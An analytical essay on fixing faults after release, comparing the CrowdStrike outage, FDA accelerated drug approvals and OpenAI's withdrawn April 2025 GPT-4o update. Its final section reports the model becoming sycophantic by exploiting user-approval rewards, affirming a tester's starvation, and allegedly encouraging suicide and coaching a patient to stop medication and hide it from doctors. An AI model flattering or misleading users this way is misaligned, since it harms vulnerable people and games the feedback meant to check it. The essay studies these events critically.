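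CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, almost 11 days after the release. Since the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, the 99% figure suggests a nearly complete recovery.

The 97% figure also counts machines that never crashed, so it overstates the share of crashed machines that had recovered. If the update had crashed 30% of all the machines, for example, 97% online would mean that one crashed machine in ten was still down after five days.

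### What customers lost and what CrowdStrike paid

The count of 8.5 million devices comes from Microsoft. Doan and Day (2024) noted in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* that this was under 1% of all Windows devices. That share is a poor measure of the harm, since a machine that checks in airline passengers matters far more than most.

The best-known estimate of a single customer's loss comes from Delta Air Lines. Its chief executive put the loss at $500 million in lost revenue and extra costs, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Delta said it had cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, affecting about 1.3 million people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Delta was threatening to sue when it gave the $500 million figure, so it had a reason to give a high number.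 But the figure leaves out the passengers' own time, which would add $130 million if each of them lost $100 worth.

CrowdStrike's own costs are easier to find. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the company's annual accounts, lists expenses from the incident of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, after insurance. CrowdStrike (2026) reported only another $3.6 million for the six months to July 2026, because it recovered $14.5 million more than it spent in the last three of those months. The total is about $181 million, a little under 2% of the company's revenue in the two years after the outage.

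Little of this money seems to have gone to customers. In the six months to July 2025, CrowdStrike recorded $74.0 million of its $75.4 million in incident costs as general and administrative expenses, where companies usually put legal fees. It made some settlement offers to customers, but describes the amount as immaterial and expects its insurers to cover all of it. It also gave customers "commitment packages", but the note does not include their cost.

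Delta was only one customer, so a rough estimate of the share of losses CrowdStrike bore requires an assumption about other customers' losses. In the table below, $100 per machine covers an hour or two of a technician's time, and $500 adds a day or so of lost work. The last column shows how much the estimate would change if the commitment packages had cost CrowdStrike $200 million, an invented figure.

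| Losses outside CrowdStrike | Total, before compensation | Share CrowdStrike bore | Share with $200 million in packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta's claim alone | $500 million | 27% | 56% |
| Delta's claim plus $100 per machine | $1.35 billion | 12% | 25% |
| Delta's claim plus $500 per machine | $4.75 billion | 4% | 8% |

The first row is unrealistic because other customers certainly lost something. The other two rows suggest that CrowdStrike bore between 4% and 25% of the total. Delta may have exaggerated its claim, but halving it raises the share in the middle row only from 12% to 14%.

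These figures leave out any customers CrowdStrike lost. It must have lost some business, but by July 2026 its annual recurring revenue was 25% higher than a year earlier and it reported that customer retention had improved. The commitment packages may have helped keep some customers from leaving.

### The liability cap and the Delta lawsuit

CrowdStrike's contract with Delta limits its liability to what TechTarget described as "single-digit millions" of dollars. If the limit applies, Delta can recover at most about 2% of what it says it lost. Gross negligence or wilful misconduct would override the limit, and CrowdStrike denies both.

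A cap can be reasonable between two large companies. A supplier that had to insure every airline against lost flights would charge more for its software, and a fully insured airline would have less reason to prepare for computer failures. CrowdStrike blames Delta's slow recovery on the state of Delta's systems and points out that American and United were running again much sooner. If CrowdStrike is right, Delta could have avoided some of its loss, and a cap gives it a reason to invest in recovery.

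The cap also gives the supplier less reason to take care, because it pays nothing for a customer's losses above the limit. Delta could in principle have asked for a discount in return, but to know how large it should be, Delta would have had to know how CrowdStrike tested its rules. According to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*, Delta says that it had not enabled automatic updates and that CrowdStrike forced this one through. If so, Delta may have thought it had more control over updates than it did.

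Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to continue but dismissed its claim of fraud by omission. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta has not proved gross negligence by this ruling, because a court deciding a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge calling these standards "indulgent". CrowdStrike stated in its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

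Passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. They had no contract with it and sued for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. They may still recover something from Delta, since a judge ruled in January 2026 that its customers could pursue some of their claims against the airline (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*).

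Investors also sued CrowdStrike, alleging in part that its leaders had put speed first to maximise profits. Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case because the investors had not given enough reason to think that executives had a motive to mislead them or were severely reckless about the truth of their statements. The ruling concerned what the company told investors, so it is weak evidence about the quality of its testing.

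### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike fixed the particular fault in several places. Within eight days, it was checking that the number of fields matched the number of values whenever it built a new sensor. It also changed the sensor to stop it reading past the end of the list, and corrected the number of values to 21.

CrowdStrike then expanded its automated tests to try a specific value in every field. It now tests every new set of rules before release, even if it has already tested the feature they use. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its process from development to release.

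CrowdStrike also began releasing new rules in stages. Customers can now choose where and when to install them, and can subscribe to notes describing each update. A bank could install new rules on its office laptops immediately and on its payment servers a day later. The servers would have slightly weaker protection but a lower risk of an outage.

### Was the missing staging justified?

Attackers change their methods quickly, and a customer that waits weeks for a fully tested update might suffer a break-in that the new rules would have prevented. So it was reasonable for CrowdStrike to test its rules less than new sensor code. The July rules were also more urgent than an ordinary new feature, since they were meant to collect data on possible new attack methods.

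But a staged release doesn't have to take weeks. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of machines and taken the same 78 minutes to react, the update would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. That many simultaneous crashes would still have been easy to notice.

Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how often updates fail. If one in 10,000 caused the total damage in the middle row of the table, about $1.5 billion, a first stage of 1% would save an average of about $150,000 per update. CrowdStrike should then stage an update unless the delay would cost customers more than that in extra break-ins. CrowdStrike's own costs were only $181 million, so staging would save the company itself about $18,000 per update. A company that counted only its own costs would therefore skip staging in many cases where its customers would want it.

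An urgent update could still justify skipping the wait. If attackers were breaking into ten more customers every hour, at a cost of $1 million each, an hour's delay would cost $10 million. The July update does not seem to have been that urgent. It was meant to gather information rather than to stop an attack under way, and CrowdStrike had not released a rule of this type since April. Waiting a few more hours would probably have done customers little harm, and running the file on a test machine would have taken even less time.

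CrowdStrike could fairly answer that criticising it for not testing the 21st field is hindsight. A missing check always looks easy once everyone knows what it would have caught, and a company can't run every easy check it can think of. This defence is weaker for the lack of a staged rollout, because staging protects against faults that nobody has thought of, and CrowdStrike already staged new versions of its sensor.

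It is harder to tell whether CrowdStrike took less care because it could easily withdraw a faulty update. The company did not list this among its reasons for trusting the update, and its account fits a sincere but mistaken belief that faulty rules could not crash a machine. But moral hazard does not require bad faith, and a company that expected to pay for most of the damage would have had more reason to check that belief. Customers couldn't easily check it themselves, and before the outage they had no way to delay the rules until they saw what happened on other customers' machines.

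## Drugs approved early on condition of later trials

CrowdStrike decided for itself how much to test its updates, but a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992 the FDA has run a programme called accelerated approval, in which it accepts weaker evidence before sale but requires the company to run further trials afterwards. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the drug does not perform as hoped. The programme openly trades testing before sale for later correction, and the FDA is supposed to take harm to patients into account when it makes that trade.

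### The terms of the bargain

For regular approval, a company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. This can take years for cancer drugs, because researchers have to wait to see how long patients survive. Accelerated approval lets the company rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour that the FDA thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then runs a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one.

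Fortune (2024) reported that the programme began as a way to get HIV drugs to patients sooner, and that 85% of accelerated approvals now go to cancer drugs. Each approval covers one indication (a particular use of the drug), so a drug can lose approval for one use and keep it for others.

The evidence for early approval is often limited. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, examined the main trials behind 133 FDA approvals that were later converted to regular approval or withdrawn. The median trial had 130 patients, and 90 of the 133 trials had no comparison group.

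Withdrawing an approval costs little compared with recalling a car. But it doesn't help a patient who spent her last year on a drug that didn't work, and the company normally keeps the money it made.

### What happened to the cancer drugs

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu et al., 2024) followed 46 indications that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 (43%) had shown an improvement in survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, 19 had not, and 7 had no results yet.

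The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine conversions were for drugs that had not shown this kind of benefit. Ten indications were withdrawn, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

Many conversions to full approval were not based on survival or quality of life in the confirmatory trial. In the wider group of approvals from 2013 to 2023, 29 of 48 conversions again relied on surrogate measures. One of the 48 (2%) went ahead despite a negative trial, according to HealthDay's *AACR*. A surrogate may be the only practical measure for a slow cancer, but it leaves open much of the question that the later trial was supposed to answer. Edward Cliff, one of the researchers, pointed out in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) that the FDA gives up much of its leverage over a company when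 it converts an approval.

Tibau and colleagues cover a longer period, from 1992 to 2022. Of 167 cancer indications given accelerated approval in those years, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval by August 2024, 31 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still pending. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years, both overall and for drugs whose confirmatory trial was under way at approval, but 7.3 years when no trial was yet under way.

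A company already selling its drug has less reason to hurry a trial that might end the sales. Once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. Both could explain the gap, but with only 31 withdrawals, it might also reflect differences between the drugs.

Withdrawals seem to have become faster. In the 2013–2017 group, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, according to AACR. Part of this fall is due to the study's end date, because a drug approved in 2017 had not been on sale for 9.9 years by then.

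Even when a confirmatory trial finishes on time, its results can come years after approval. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that the FDA allowed a median of 49 months for the confirmatory trials of drugs approved between 2012 and 2017. Some trials also run late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counted 67 US approvals that rested on trials without a comparison group and still awaited confirmation in August 2025. For 18 of them, the confirmatory trial's deadline had already passed.

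### Makena and the 2022 reform

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, is the best-known example of a slow withdrawal. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011. In March 2019 the company announced that the drug had neither reduced early births nor improved the babies' health in the confirmatory trial. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023.

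Makena was therefore on sale for 12 years, including four after the trial had failed. The FDA had the power to withdraw the drug throughout that time, but the company could keep selling it while contesting the decision.

Congress changed the law in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, companies must report on their progress every six months, and the withdrawal procedure is shorter. The FDA says the changes let it withdraw approvals more quickly (Foster 2024, *Many cancer drugs still unproven 5 years after accelerated approval*).

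The rule about starting trials early addresses the delay that the 7.3-year figure suggests, but the FDA could still get prompt results from a trial that doesn't measure what matters to patients.

### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles and mostly affects boys. Patients receive it as a single infusion. In June 2023 the FDA gave it accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds who could still walk, because it made their muscles produce a shortened form of the protein they lacked.

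The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, missed its main goal later that year. Treated boys did not score significantly better on a movement scale than boys given a placebo. In June 2024 the FDA still granted regular approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports that one patient died of liver failure in March 2025 and another died in June after liver damage. Neither could walk, so both belonged to the group with the weaker evidence. Treatment of that group stopped after the deaths. In November 2025 the FDA formally limited the approval to patients who can walk and added its most prominent type of warning.

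That was much quicker than the withdrawal of Makena, but it could protect only patients who had not yet had the infusion, because a gene therapy, unlike a course of pills, cannot be stopped once it has been given. Even prompt withdrawal is therefore a weak substitute for earlier testing of treatments like this.

It may still have been right to keep Elevidys available to patients who can walk. Sarepta Therapeutics reported in *Sarepta Announces Positive Topline Three-Year EMBARK Results* that the disease had progressed at least 70% more slowly in treated boys on two tests of movement. However, the boys on the placebo had received the drug after the first year, so the company compared 52 treated boys with 73 untreated boys from outside the trial. Statistical matching makes such groups more alike, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

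Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) announced a study aimed at making the treatment safer for patients who cannot walk, in which about 25 of them take an immune-suppressing drug before the infusion. In a later statement, Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) said it expected 12-week results in early 2027. The company's chief executive had called liver injury a known risk of this type of gene therapy, which suggests that such a small study could reasonably have come before the wider approval of 2024.

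### A model of testing and withdrawal

In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) work out how much testing should come before approval when learning continues afterwards. They begin with an imaginary planner who counts everyone's gains and losses. A product is either good or bad, and q is the planner's current estimate of the probability that it is good.

In the first phase the planner can test the product, at a cost of c per unit of time. Good results raise q and bad results lower it. In the second phase the product is on sale, and society gains v_G per unit of time if it is good, or suffers a loss, v_B, if it is bad. The expected gain is

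q·v_G + (1 − q)·v_B

Use of the product continues to provide information, possibly at a different speed. Learning this way has no direct cost, but it harms society if the product is bad.

The best plan sets three thresholds for q. The planner abandons the product if q falls to s during testing, adopts it if q rises to S, and later withdraws it if q falls to z. In an invented example, a good drug yields a net gain of 100 a year and a bad one a net loss of 100, and the thresholds are 20% for s, 35% for z and 80% for S. A drug that starts at 50% goes into testing. The planner approves it if the results raise q to 80%, and withdraws it if reports from patients later bring q down to 35%.

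The expected gain is zero when q is 50%, but the planner waits until q reaches 80% to approve the drug because more testing could prevent harm to patients. After approval, it keeps the drug on the market even if q falls somewhat below 50%, because withdrawal is permanent in the model and the next reports may be better. Before approval, it keeps testing even when q is below 35%, because in the model a test costs money but harms nobody.

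The option to withdraw is a reason to approve sooner. If approval were permanent, the planner would want q to be higher than 80% before approving.

Henry and colleagues then replace the planner with a firm that earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, the extreme case in which all the harm from a bad product falls on others. Testing would cost money and delay sales, so without regulation the firm launches at once. It also never withdraws the product, however cheap withdrawal is, because bad news about the product doesn't reduce its income. Real drug companies do lose sales and reputation when a drug fails, but the assumption is not far-fetched where patients and doctors can't judge a drug for themselves.

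### Liability, ordered withdrawal or prior approval

Suppose the firm earns 40 a year, while a good drug is still worth 100 to society and a bad one still costs 100. The other 60 of a good drug's value goes to patients and the public.

Liability makes the firm pay for each year that a bad drug is on sale. A payment of 140 would cancel the firm's income of 40 and leave it with the whole loss of 100. The firm would then gain 40 from a good drug and lose 100 from a bad one, so it would break even only when q was about 71%. Such a firm gives up on promising drugs and withdraws others too early.

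A charge of 80 works better. The firm gains 40 from a good drug and loses 40 on a bad one, so it breaks even at a 50% chance that the drug is good, as society does, and withdraws the drug at the right time. But it pays the full cost of testing while its gains and losses are only 40% of society's, so it tests too little, abandoning some drugs too soon and launching others too soon. Henry and colleagues prove that the best charge is below full compensation, and that even this charge does not fully solve the problem. If the firm could capture the full 100 from a good drug, full liability would be enough to give the right result.

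A regulator could instead order withdrawal when q falls to z. The firm then loses its future sales but pays nothing for past harm. It always does some testing, since a product launched at z would come off the market immediately. It also keeps testing weak products for longer than it would under a level of liability that led it to withdraw at the same point.

If the regulator must also approve the drug before launch, it sets both S and z, and the firm decides only when to give up testing. A regulator with both powers can do at least as well as one that can only order withdrawals, because it could always set S at the point where the firm would have chosen to launch.

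The best combination depends on how much of a good product's value the firm fails to capture. When that part is small, liability works better than approval and withdrawal powers alone. Adding some liability to those powers stops the firm from persisting too long with poor products and achieves exactly the planner's result.

When the benefits the firm doesn't capture are large, it may not test promising products at all, and liability makes this more likely. The regulator should then drop liability and set both standards somewhat lower than the planner would. Henry and colleagues put drugs in this group because of their large health benefits.

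This is a good argument for accelerated approval, but the model assumes that the regulator sees the bad news and withdraws the product as soon as q reaches the threshold. Henry and colleagues themselves describe post-approval supervision of drugs as lenient and side-effect reporting as unreliable. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Makena's last four years on sale.

### When undoing a decision is costly

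Withdrawal was free in that model. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, add a cost, k, of undoing an activity that the regulator has allowed. The regulator learns the activity's true yearly value, θ, only after it has begun. The future counts n times as much as the first period, so the regulator should undo the activity only if the future harm, −nθ, is greater than k. The expected value of allowing it is

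E[θ] + n·P(keep)·E[θ | keep] − k·P(undo)

Suppose an activity has a 40% chance of gaining 10 per period and a 60% chance of losing 10, and that n, the number of later periods, is 4. Its average value in the first period is −2, so a regulator who could never reverse the decision should block it. If reversal is free, allowing the activity is worth −2 + 16 = 14, because the regulator can stop it if it turns out badly and keep the later gains if it turns out well. Each unit of k, the cost of reversal, reduces this value by 0.6, because there is a 60% chance that the regulator will have to reverse the decision. If k is more than about 23, the regulator should block the activity.

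If k is above 40, the regulator would not stop even a harmful activity it had allowed, because the remaining harm is only 40. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a firm able to choose k will take advantage of this by making reversal more costly than is best for society. They suggest that Facebook did something similar when it integrated WhatsApp into its other services after regulators approved the takeover.

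For a drug, part of k is the distress of patients who believe it is helping them and would lose it. They may campaign to keep it, as some ChatGPT users did when OpenAI withdrew a model they liked. The number of such patients is likely to grow the longer the drug stays on sale, even if the company didn't intend this.

The threat of reversal can also deter a firm from starting a worthwhile activity. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a regulator may then do better to promise not to review its decision. Such a promise can be right only when the firm gains less from the activity than society does. They also find that later review can be beneficial because a firm may behave better to avoid a reversal.

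### Patients who gained from earlier access

A person with advanced cancer may die before a confirmatory trial finishes, so requiring that trial before approval can keep them from ever getting a drug that works.

The gains have been substantial. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied 90 indications approved from 2012 to 2020, using data from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. About 179,000 Medicare patients received these drugs before the FDA made a final decision on the drugs' status. Compared with waiting, early access gave these patients an estimated 76,164 extra years of life, an average of about five months each.

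The gain in years of life was very uneven. Three indications, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of it, while 41 of the 90 produced none and four shortened lives. About 30,000 patients received drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

These are estimates from a model based on trial results. When the insurance records did not show which use a drug was prescribed for, Naci and colleagues assigned the prescription to the use with a survival benefit, which may exaggerate the gain. But the study leaves out younger patients, so the national total could well be larger.

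Opponents of early approval need to account for the 76,164 years gained. They could argue that the FDA should be more selective. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, drugs whose early trials showed little benefit had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal. Limiting early access to drugs with stronger early results might therefore keep much of the gain, although some useful drugs would reach patients later.

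### How late withdrawal raises the standard for approval

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of withdrawal matters. Let b be the yearly benefit of a drug that works and h the yearly harm of one that doesn't, including side effects and the loss of better treatment. Early approval gives patients a good drug t₁ years sooner, but leaves a bad one on sale for t₂ years. It is worthwhile on average if

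q·b·t₁ > (1 − q)·h·t₂

Suppose that the confirmatory trial takes four years, so t₁ is 4. The table gives the lowest q that justifies early approval.

| When a bad drug leaves the market | If its yearly harm equals a good drug's benefit | If its yearly harm is a quarter of that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the trial fails | 50% | 20% |
| Four years after the trial fails | 67% | 33% |
| Eight years after the trial fails | 75% | 43% |

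The power to withdraw a drug justifies less testing before approval only to the extent that the regulator will use it in time. A regulator that expects a withdrawal to take four years, as the FDA's withdrawal of Makena did, should therefore ask for considerably better evidence before approval.

The period of early access also tends to be shorter for useful drugs than for the others, which weakens the case for early approval. Among the six breast cancer indications that Naci and colleagues studied, those with a survival benefit got a final decision after an average of 16.3 months, and those without one after 36.4 months. With that ratio, the required q is 69% in the first column and 36% in the second.

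The threat of withdrawal would be more credible if approval expired on a fixed date unless the trial had succeeded. The company would then lose sales by delaying the trial, and could no longer gain time by contesting a withdrawal. But patients would lose access to a good drug if its trial ran late through no fault of the company, and the FDA would come under pressure to extend the date.

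## GPT-4o, April 2025: an AI update withdrawn within days

The FDA took four years to withdraw Makena after its confirmatory trial failed. In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main AI model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticed the fault and withdrew the update, all in about five days. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when this was bad for them. GPT-4o was hosted on OpenAI's own servers, so nobody had to repair machines by hand the way CrowdStrike's customers did.

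OpenAI had also argued publicly for years that it should release AI systems early and learn from their use. That argument should be easy to defend when the problem is a chatbot's bad personality.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable systems, watches how people use them, and applies what it learns to the next one. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), who heads OpenAI, traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model that the company was nervous about releasing in full. He now thinks the worry was misplaced, but says it led the company to its strategy.

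One argument for the strategy is that developers learn from real use. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a new system. This would be true even if every fix were expensive, just as carmakers learn from accidents that didn't occur in testing.

The same page also covers how easily OpenAI can fix a model after release. Because OpenAI offers its most capable models through its own services, it can monitor misuse, act on it, and keep adding safeguards. This would be an advantage even if the company learned nothing from real use that it could not have learned in a laboratory. Altman's promise to "learn quickly and course-correct" covers both learning from real use and fixing problems after release.

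The doctrine also covers learning by everyone else. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt and to write rules while the stakes are fairly low. (By AGI, artificial general intelligence, OpenAI means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) Releasing weaker systems first is also meant to give society more than one chance to get things right. In the basic model, this adaptation would reduce the harm that each fault does in later releases, but only if each step is small and slow enough for people to adjust before the next.

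The need to learn about a system is a reason to start with a small release, as with exploratory oil wells. OpenAI took this position on its 2023 page, promising to release systems gradually to a "steadily broadening group of people". Cheap fixes can justify a wide release, but only where the fix also ends the harm.

OpenAI restated the doctrine in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes progress towards AGI as continuous, so that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, makes a more basic objection in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*.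 It argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that.

OpenAI allows for exceptions. It says it may confine a dangerous model to a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model has produced. It also accepts that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones. So OpenAI and its critics agree that some systems are too dangerous to learn from in public, but they disagree about how much evidence of danger should be required to hold one back. Brundage's objection also applies to releases that don't threaten anyone's survival.

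### What changed in the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update went wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

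The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

People often prefer an answer that agrees with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model exploits quirks in the people who judge it, so that its answers look better without being better. Iterative deployment relies on information from real use to reveal faults, but in this case that information had probably helped to cause one.

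OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published three days later, also disclosed that some of the company's testers had been uneasy before the launch.

### Why the tests did not stop it

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations of its abilities and behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

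Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of people using the old version. The company released the update because of these favourable results, despite its testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

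The trial with a small number of users was a form of staged release, and it failed because it measured approval. Users complain when a program crashes, but they may like a model that flatters them. If 55% of users prefer the flattering model, a trial with a hundred times as many people will only measure that percentage more precisely.

OpenAI's account of the episode mostly suggests a gap in what it tested. The company did not say that it had shortened its testing or relied on being able to reverse the update. But its testers' unease was a warning that it could have followed up, and reasoning about the cost of fixes shows why a developer might not do so. As an invented example, suppose the unease means a 20% chance of a serious fault, and a week of further checks costs $1 million. If a bad release would cost the company $2 million, its expected loss from launching is $400,000, which is less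 than the cost of the checks, so on its own losses alone it should launch. If users would lose another $8 million, the expected loss to everyone is $2 million, so counting their losses too, it should wait.

Users also could not easily judge the risk. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and its release notes gave too little information. Most people used ChatGPT without paying, so they couldn't demand a lower price for a less tested model. They could leave, and bad publicity presumably hurt OpenAI, so it bore some of the consequences. But because users could not observe how much care it had taken, there was room for moral hazard.

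### Three days to notice, one to roll back

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched the early reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

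Noticing the problem therefore took longer than fixing it. Even an instant rollback on Monday would have saved only a day. A smaller first release would have limited the number of people affected, but only if OpenAI was monitoring for this problem.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a very rare kind of harm could matter within a few days. If the update had done lasting harm to one in a million of them, it would have harmed 500 people before the rollback was complete.

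OpenAI changed its release rules afterwards. It said that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned an extra trial with volunteers in some cases. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

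These changes support part of the doctrine. OpenAI admitted that it had only recently understood how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier. Laboratory tests could hardly have revealed this change in people's habits. But OpenAI could have learned about it by studying how people used the existing version, without releasing a more sycophantic one.

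### Harm that the rollback could not reach

For most users the update was probably a nuisance, such as absurd praise for a bad poem, and the rollback fixed it. But a rollback cannot undo the harm if the praise has already encouraged someone to do something rash or dangerous, such as quitting a job or not eating. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI itself said that the update could fuel anger and urge people to act impulsively.

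Nobody knows how often this happened in those few days. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from shortly after the rollback, discusses reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It says that the problem existed before the update, which made it much worse. If so, the rollback returned users to a version with a milder form of the same fault.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Families have sued OpenAI over several deaths, but most of their claims extend beyond the April update. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, describes the coordinated California cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o as a product. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs in the case of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide in July 2025 at age 23, blame ChatGPT's May 2024 upgrade to GPT-4o.

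The dates also help to separate the claims. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. Shamblin died three months after OpenAI withdrew it. The update may have affected some of his earlier conversations, but he can't have been using it in those last three months.

In January 2026, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, asked ChatGPT about reducing her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping it entirely over about 25 days, and at times encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it had since discontinued the model. According to City News Service's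 *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, the company also says its newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent help.

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case. The company blames Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and questions whether his death can be attributed to any single cause. The article also describes lawsuits on behalf of people killed by others, including a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiffs still have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to those deaths. If it did, no warning to users would have protected the victims.

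In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve of the California cases and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that some plaintiffs say they suffered psychological harm themselves. Wan's parents filed their suit on 27 October 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their allegations. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier, and many of their claims resemble those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

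Another lawsuit suggests that retiring GPT-4o has not ended the dispute. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the boy's conversations with ChatGPT became troubling in January 2026 and that he died on 22 April. His parents' allegations are also unproven. GPT-4o had been removed from ChatGPT more than two months before his death, so the part of their claim that covers the period after its removal can't be about that model.

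If the families are right about the original model, the April rollback undid the latest change but restored a version that was already dangerous for some users. In that case, it succeeded only by a narrow standard, because a rollback can make a product only as safe as the version it restores.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether. Many users protested. Some had come to rely on GPT-4o's warmth or thought of it as a friend, and they found GPT-5 cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It finally removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

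The August withdrawal was technically about as easy as the April one, but users had known the April update for only a few days, while many had known GPT-4o for more than a year. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's cost of reversal, k, was therefore much larger in August, and users bore a good deal of it. Their distress was a real loss and a fair reason to give them more notice.

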